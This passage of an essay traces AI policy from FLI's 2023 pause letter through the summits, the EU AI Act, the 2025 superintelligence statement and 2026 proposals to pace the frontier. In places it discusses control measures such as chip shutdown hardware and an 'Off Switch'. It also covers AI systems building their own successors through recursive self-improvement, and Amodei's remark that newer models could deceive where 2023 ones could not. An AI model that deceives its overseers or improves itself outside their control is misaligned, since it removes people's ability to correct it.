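People worried about advanced AI also had a more direct route into the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes the role of CSET, a research centre that depended almost entirely on funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with risks from AI. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and his colleague Ben Buchanan joined the administration around early 2021. Matheny later ran the research institute RAND, whose staff reportedly helped to write the order. Specialists like these would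 have known about training compute without the letter.

### The Bletchley summit and the Statement on AI Risk

The Guardian judged that the letter had added momentum towards the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. This judgment has some documentary support, because the twelve European lawmakers cited the letter in their reply and also asked for a global summit. But they addressed von der Leyen and Biden, and nothing shows that Sunak acted on their request.

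Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day of the summit, explains it without mentioning the letter. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he treats the summit as Sunak's own initiative and "something of a coup" for a country whose reputation had suffered since Brexit. In his view, leading the world on AI had considerable advantages for Britain and no obvious downside. He also suggests that the summit put pressure on Washington, where Biden signed his order two days before it opened.

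A second public warning fits the timing better. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed it. None of them had signed the pause letter. Sunak shared the statement and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." About a week later, he announced the summit. Von der Leyen quoted the statement that September, in the speech that Mazzini later complained about.

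It was much easier to support because its signatories did not have to stop doing anything. The heads of the laboratories could sign it and continue their work, and politicians could endorse it without endorsing a moratorium. Critics said this made it good publicity for the companies. Even so, a prime minister is likely to pay more attention when the people building the technology say that it could kill everyone.

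The letter might still deserve some indirect credit if it made the statement possible. Many people signed both, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, and Tegmark believed that the letter had made the subject safe to discuss. But two months after the letter, the statement's organisers wrote in an accompanying text that it was still difficult to speak up about the most severe risks. They also chose a single sentence over a longer letter because they wanted broader agreement. The letter may have encouraged them, shown them what to avoid, or both.

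At Bletchley, governments did not seriously discuss a halt. Martin found the declaration thin on detail and the participants in polite but fundamental disagreement. Some feared extinction, and Russell had put their case before the summit. Meta's delegation was optimistic. Martin placed himself in between, with those who regard AI as a set of separate and manageable security problems. He worried that talk of extinction would divert effort from these problems, as he thought warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" had once diverted effort from internet security. The summit did start a continuing series of meetings, with the next ones due in South Korea and France.

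### What lasted

The summits came closest to a pause in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within them. The promise looks much more like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy than FLI's letter, and it has the same weakness as that policy, because it is voluntary and the companies set their own limits.

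Any momentum the letter may have added in 2023 had mostly faded by the Paris summit of February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and focused it on investment and public benefit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration.

Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Any later president could have revoked it because it was an executive order. Its reporting rules also relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Chilson argued could not support them. Less than a month after the revocation, xAI announced Grok-3, which would have exceeded the order's threshold. The order was the measure that most resembled FLI's list, but it ended before the public release of any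 model known to exceed that threshold.

The European rules have lasted longer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes these rules as a shift from reacting to AI towards governing it in advance, which is broadly what FLI wanted, but questions how enforceable they are. Mazzini would now like to stop the Act or change it substantially. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments presented as simplification, but Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls them largely cosmetic and argues that they only give the EU more time.

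## What does the 2025 call for a prohibition show about the pause strategy?

By the autumn of 2025 Biden's order had been revoked, the summits had turned to investment, and the EU's rules did not limit how powerful a system companies could build. On 22 October FLI tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In a short introduction FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

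Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. FLI's list of open letters wrongly dates the statement to September 2025, and its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), carries the incorrect date of 27 March 2026.

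### The signatories and the poll

AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak, who had also signed the pause letter, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had not. The bigger change was in the other signatories, who included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry and Meghan; Paolo Benanti, the Pope's AI adviser; and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who backed Trump early. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

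This breadth did not extend to the White House. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, who led on AI policy, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

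FLI counted more than 15,000 signatures by the end of the first day and nearly 65,000 by its next monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Later counts conflict. FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures in both February and June 2026, while the statement's own site showed 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is still more than twice the pause letter's total.

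Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" and then chose how developers should proceed. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content with development through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

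Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5% who had chosen "as quickly as possible", so his figure includes people who were unsure and people happy to leave the matter to business. The 64% who wanted to wait or never build superintelligence is a much fairer figure.

Even that figure depends partly on the description respondents read. It told them that many researchers thought AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". But they also read about "enormous benefits", and two-thirds agreed that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build such systems. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the worry, since 79% of respondents who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do considered possible human extinction a good reason not to proceed,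 compared with 48% of those who scored badly.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A pause was as popular as a prohibition by FLI's own numbers, so unpopularity can't be the reason FLI stopped asking for a pause.

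### What changed between the two texts

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term |
| What ends the stop | Time, with shared safety protocols due by then | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
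| Who must act | AI laboratories, or governments if they don't | Nobody named, though a prohibition implies governments |
| Best-known signatories | AI researchers, other academics, technology executives | The same kinds of people, plus political, military and religious figures and celebrities |

The statement is harsher than the letter because the prohibition could last for decades, since scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe. But it is milder because it covers something that nobody had built, whereas the letter would have interrupted the laboratories' next training runs. A person could sign the statement and still use or sell any AI product on the market. FLI emphasised this in the press release, saying that the leading figures were calling for "secure innovation" through controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development".

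Anthony Aguirre had already worked out what a prohibition might involve. He first posted his essay on the subject in November 2023, eight months after the letter, and expanded it in March 2025. The later version, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), proposes that governments cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at that speed would reach the cap on total computation in about four months. Developers would have to report totals above 10²⁵ FLOP or speeds above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

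No model had reached the 10²⁷ cap when Aguirre proposed it. The cap is nearly 50 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and about twice its estimate for Grok-3. In 2023 FLI had set the limit at the most powerful model in existence, so any further progress would have exceeded it. Under Aguirre's cap, companies could have kept training more powerful models for a while before they reached the limit.

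He didn't think caps would be enough, so he also wanted strict liability for systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A system that lacked one of the three properties could qualify for lighter treatment, as a self-driving car would, because it is autonomous but can only drive. Developers would need licences, and for the most capable systems they would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before building them.

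All this is far more detailed than the one sentence FLI published that October. But Aguirre explains why a single sentence might be useful. He wrote that the "key missing ingredient" was the political and social will to take control of AI development. FLI already had a plan, and it used the statement to look for people who would support it.

### Did FLI learn from failure, or want the same thing all along?

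FLI may have turned to the law because the laboratories ignored its request. Aguirre's one-year review fits this explanation well, since he concluded in it that safety would have to come from outside the companies.

The dates fit less well. FLI had already named governments as the fallback in the pause letter, and three weeks later it published a policy brief for lawmakers that left the pause out. By 25 October 2023 it had joined the group Encode Justice in an open letter on licensing AI, with three policies for the United States to adopt. Even the statement's two conditions, public consent and proof of safety, have forerunners in the pause letter. Fortune (2023) quoted FLI as writing there that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that more powerful systems should wait until people are confident that the risks "will be manageable".

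FLI's aim was fairly constant, and it had always been willing to use the law. Losing faith in the companies doesn't fully explain the 2025 call, because FLI could have asked governments to impose the same six-month pause. Instead it changed what it wanted stopped, dropped the time limit and recruited signatories whom voters had heard of. These changes look like lessons from 2023, when the deadline made failure obvious and the many signatories from technology made it easy to dismiss the letter as a quarrel among insiders.

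This time FLI also declared a purpose in the introduction to its statement, which was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The pause letter had declared no such purpose, so Tegmark's later remarks about starting a conversation sounded to some people like an excuse. Nobody can make that complaint about the statement, but a campaign is very unlikely to fail when its declared purpose is to show that many people agree with it.

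### Can anyone ban superintelligence?

The call is vague about what it would prohibit. The introduction defines superintelligence as AI that beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release requires only "most", a standard AI might reach years earlier. FLI also doesn't say who would do the measuring, or how a developer could know before training a system that it would be superintelligent. Aguirre had written in his essay that definitions of forbidden development should be "as crisp as possible".

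Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) answered that the idea is clear enough. He reads the statement as saying that nobody may take an action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, at least under conditions like today's. He pointed out that many of the loudest critics think superintelligence is many years away. If they are right, a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, so they have little reason to object.

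This is a good reply to those critics, but it doesn't give a regulator a way to decide which training runs carry a substantial chance, and a developer will usually say that its own doesn't. A compute cap would settle the question crudely, and only for a time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most advanced models, a developer could match today's performance in five years with about a hundredth of the computation.

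In the press release, Russell said the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. That makes it sound like drug approval, and much easier to defend. But FLI used the word "ban" in its newsletter headline, and the statement requires strong public support before work may begin, which a drug company doesn't need before starting research.

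Other critics doubted that anybody could enforce a ban. *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»* (Alvy, 2025) compared it to banning rain in Galicia, one of the wettest parts of Spain. Aguirre answers that advanced AI needs special chips, which are much easier to control than software. One company makes the machines that etch them, another manufactures most of them, and a handful of others design them. Each chip could carry hardware that reveals its location, blocks connections to unapproved chips, or shuts the chip down when a licence runs out.

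That might work on companies, but it is much less clear that it would work on governments. The Internet Governance Project, which had argued against a global moratorium before the statement appeared, doubts that powers such as the United States, China and Russia would trust one another enough to stop. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and nobody could force a powerful government to comply even after catching it.

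Aguirre relies on self-interest rather than force. He thinks the United States and China must each decide that it doesn't want superintelligence, because whoever builds it will lose control of it. A treaty would then only have to assure each country that the other isn't building it. He admits that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great". The disagreement is about whether governments will see superintelligence as a weapon or as something dangerous even to its owner. If they see it as a weapon, controls on chips are unlikely to save the ban.

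The Internet Governance Project also warned that an effective moratorium would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Aguirre replies that the rules would bind only a few large companies, and that inspectors could measure how much computation a company used without seeing its data or models. But he concedes that, within a country, this looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation". He also expects faster hardware to bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, so the objection would grow stronger over time.

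*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) resolves part of this dispute by separating the ability to stop from the decision to stop. It calls a worldwide moratorium a "Halt", and the laws, institutions and technology needed to carry one out an "Off Switch". It argues that people may disagree about whether to halt, but that it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have the ability. The surveillance objection still applies, since an Off Switch also needs that monitoring. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for something similar to an Off Switch.

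### Pacing in 2026

A pause stops training for a time, while a prohibition bans one kind of system until certain conditions are met. The approach the industry came to call "pacing" is weaker than either, because companies would keep training and improving models, only more slowly.

Anthropic came closest to asking for a pause. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published on 4 June 2026, reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. Humans still chose most of the goals. If AI also learned to choose goals, it could design its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement.

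Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). According to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. This requirement is very close to FLI's insistence on "all key actors" in 2023.

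The Internet Governance Project called it a "pause revival" and traced it directly to FLI's letter. The project said Anthropic's arguments seemed more rational, but it did not think the same of the plan to research how a slowdown could work. It had once tried to help set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that knowing what to build was easy compared with getting rival states to commit to it.

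Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Telling investors that a product may soon be able to build its own successor is good advertising, but the claim could also be true.

The AI employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, eventually had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted the tools for pacing and did not ask anyone to change speed yet. They wanted the Off Switch but not the Halt: Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across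 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don’t want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry's leaders increasingly expected to need a slowdown, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, a point Sundar Pichai had made in the first week after the pause letter.

Some people were still appealing to the companies. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the writers called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it. They still wanted laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. FLI had reasoned similarly in 2023.

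Amodei (2026) gave the fullest version of the industry's view that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He linked to FLI's letter and wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so trying to make them safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers finally had something relevant to study.

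This is Carl Shulman's argument for waiting, now backed by a chief executive. It is strong against the part of the pause letter that concerned technical safety, but much weaker against the rest. FLI also wanted laboratories and governments to use the time to set up audits and track computing power, which did not require a more capable model. Amodei and the other signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for such tools in 2026. Six months would have been enough time to start building them, though not to finish.

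Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

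Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, partly answered this by outlining legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Yet one of his speed limits is effectively a short pause, triggered by a model's abilities instead of a date. It would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

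FLI welcomed pacing but did not think it was enough. In a statement on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to require companies to get a licence before developing or releasing AI systems, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted an immediate halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Inspectors would have something more definite to look for than superintelligence, because recursive self-improvement is an activity inside a company. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so someone would have to decide at what point an AI's help to its developers counts as building its successor.
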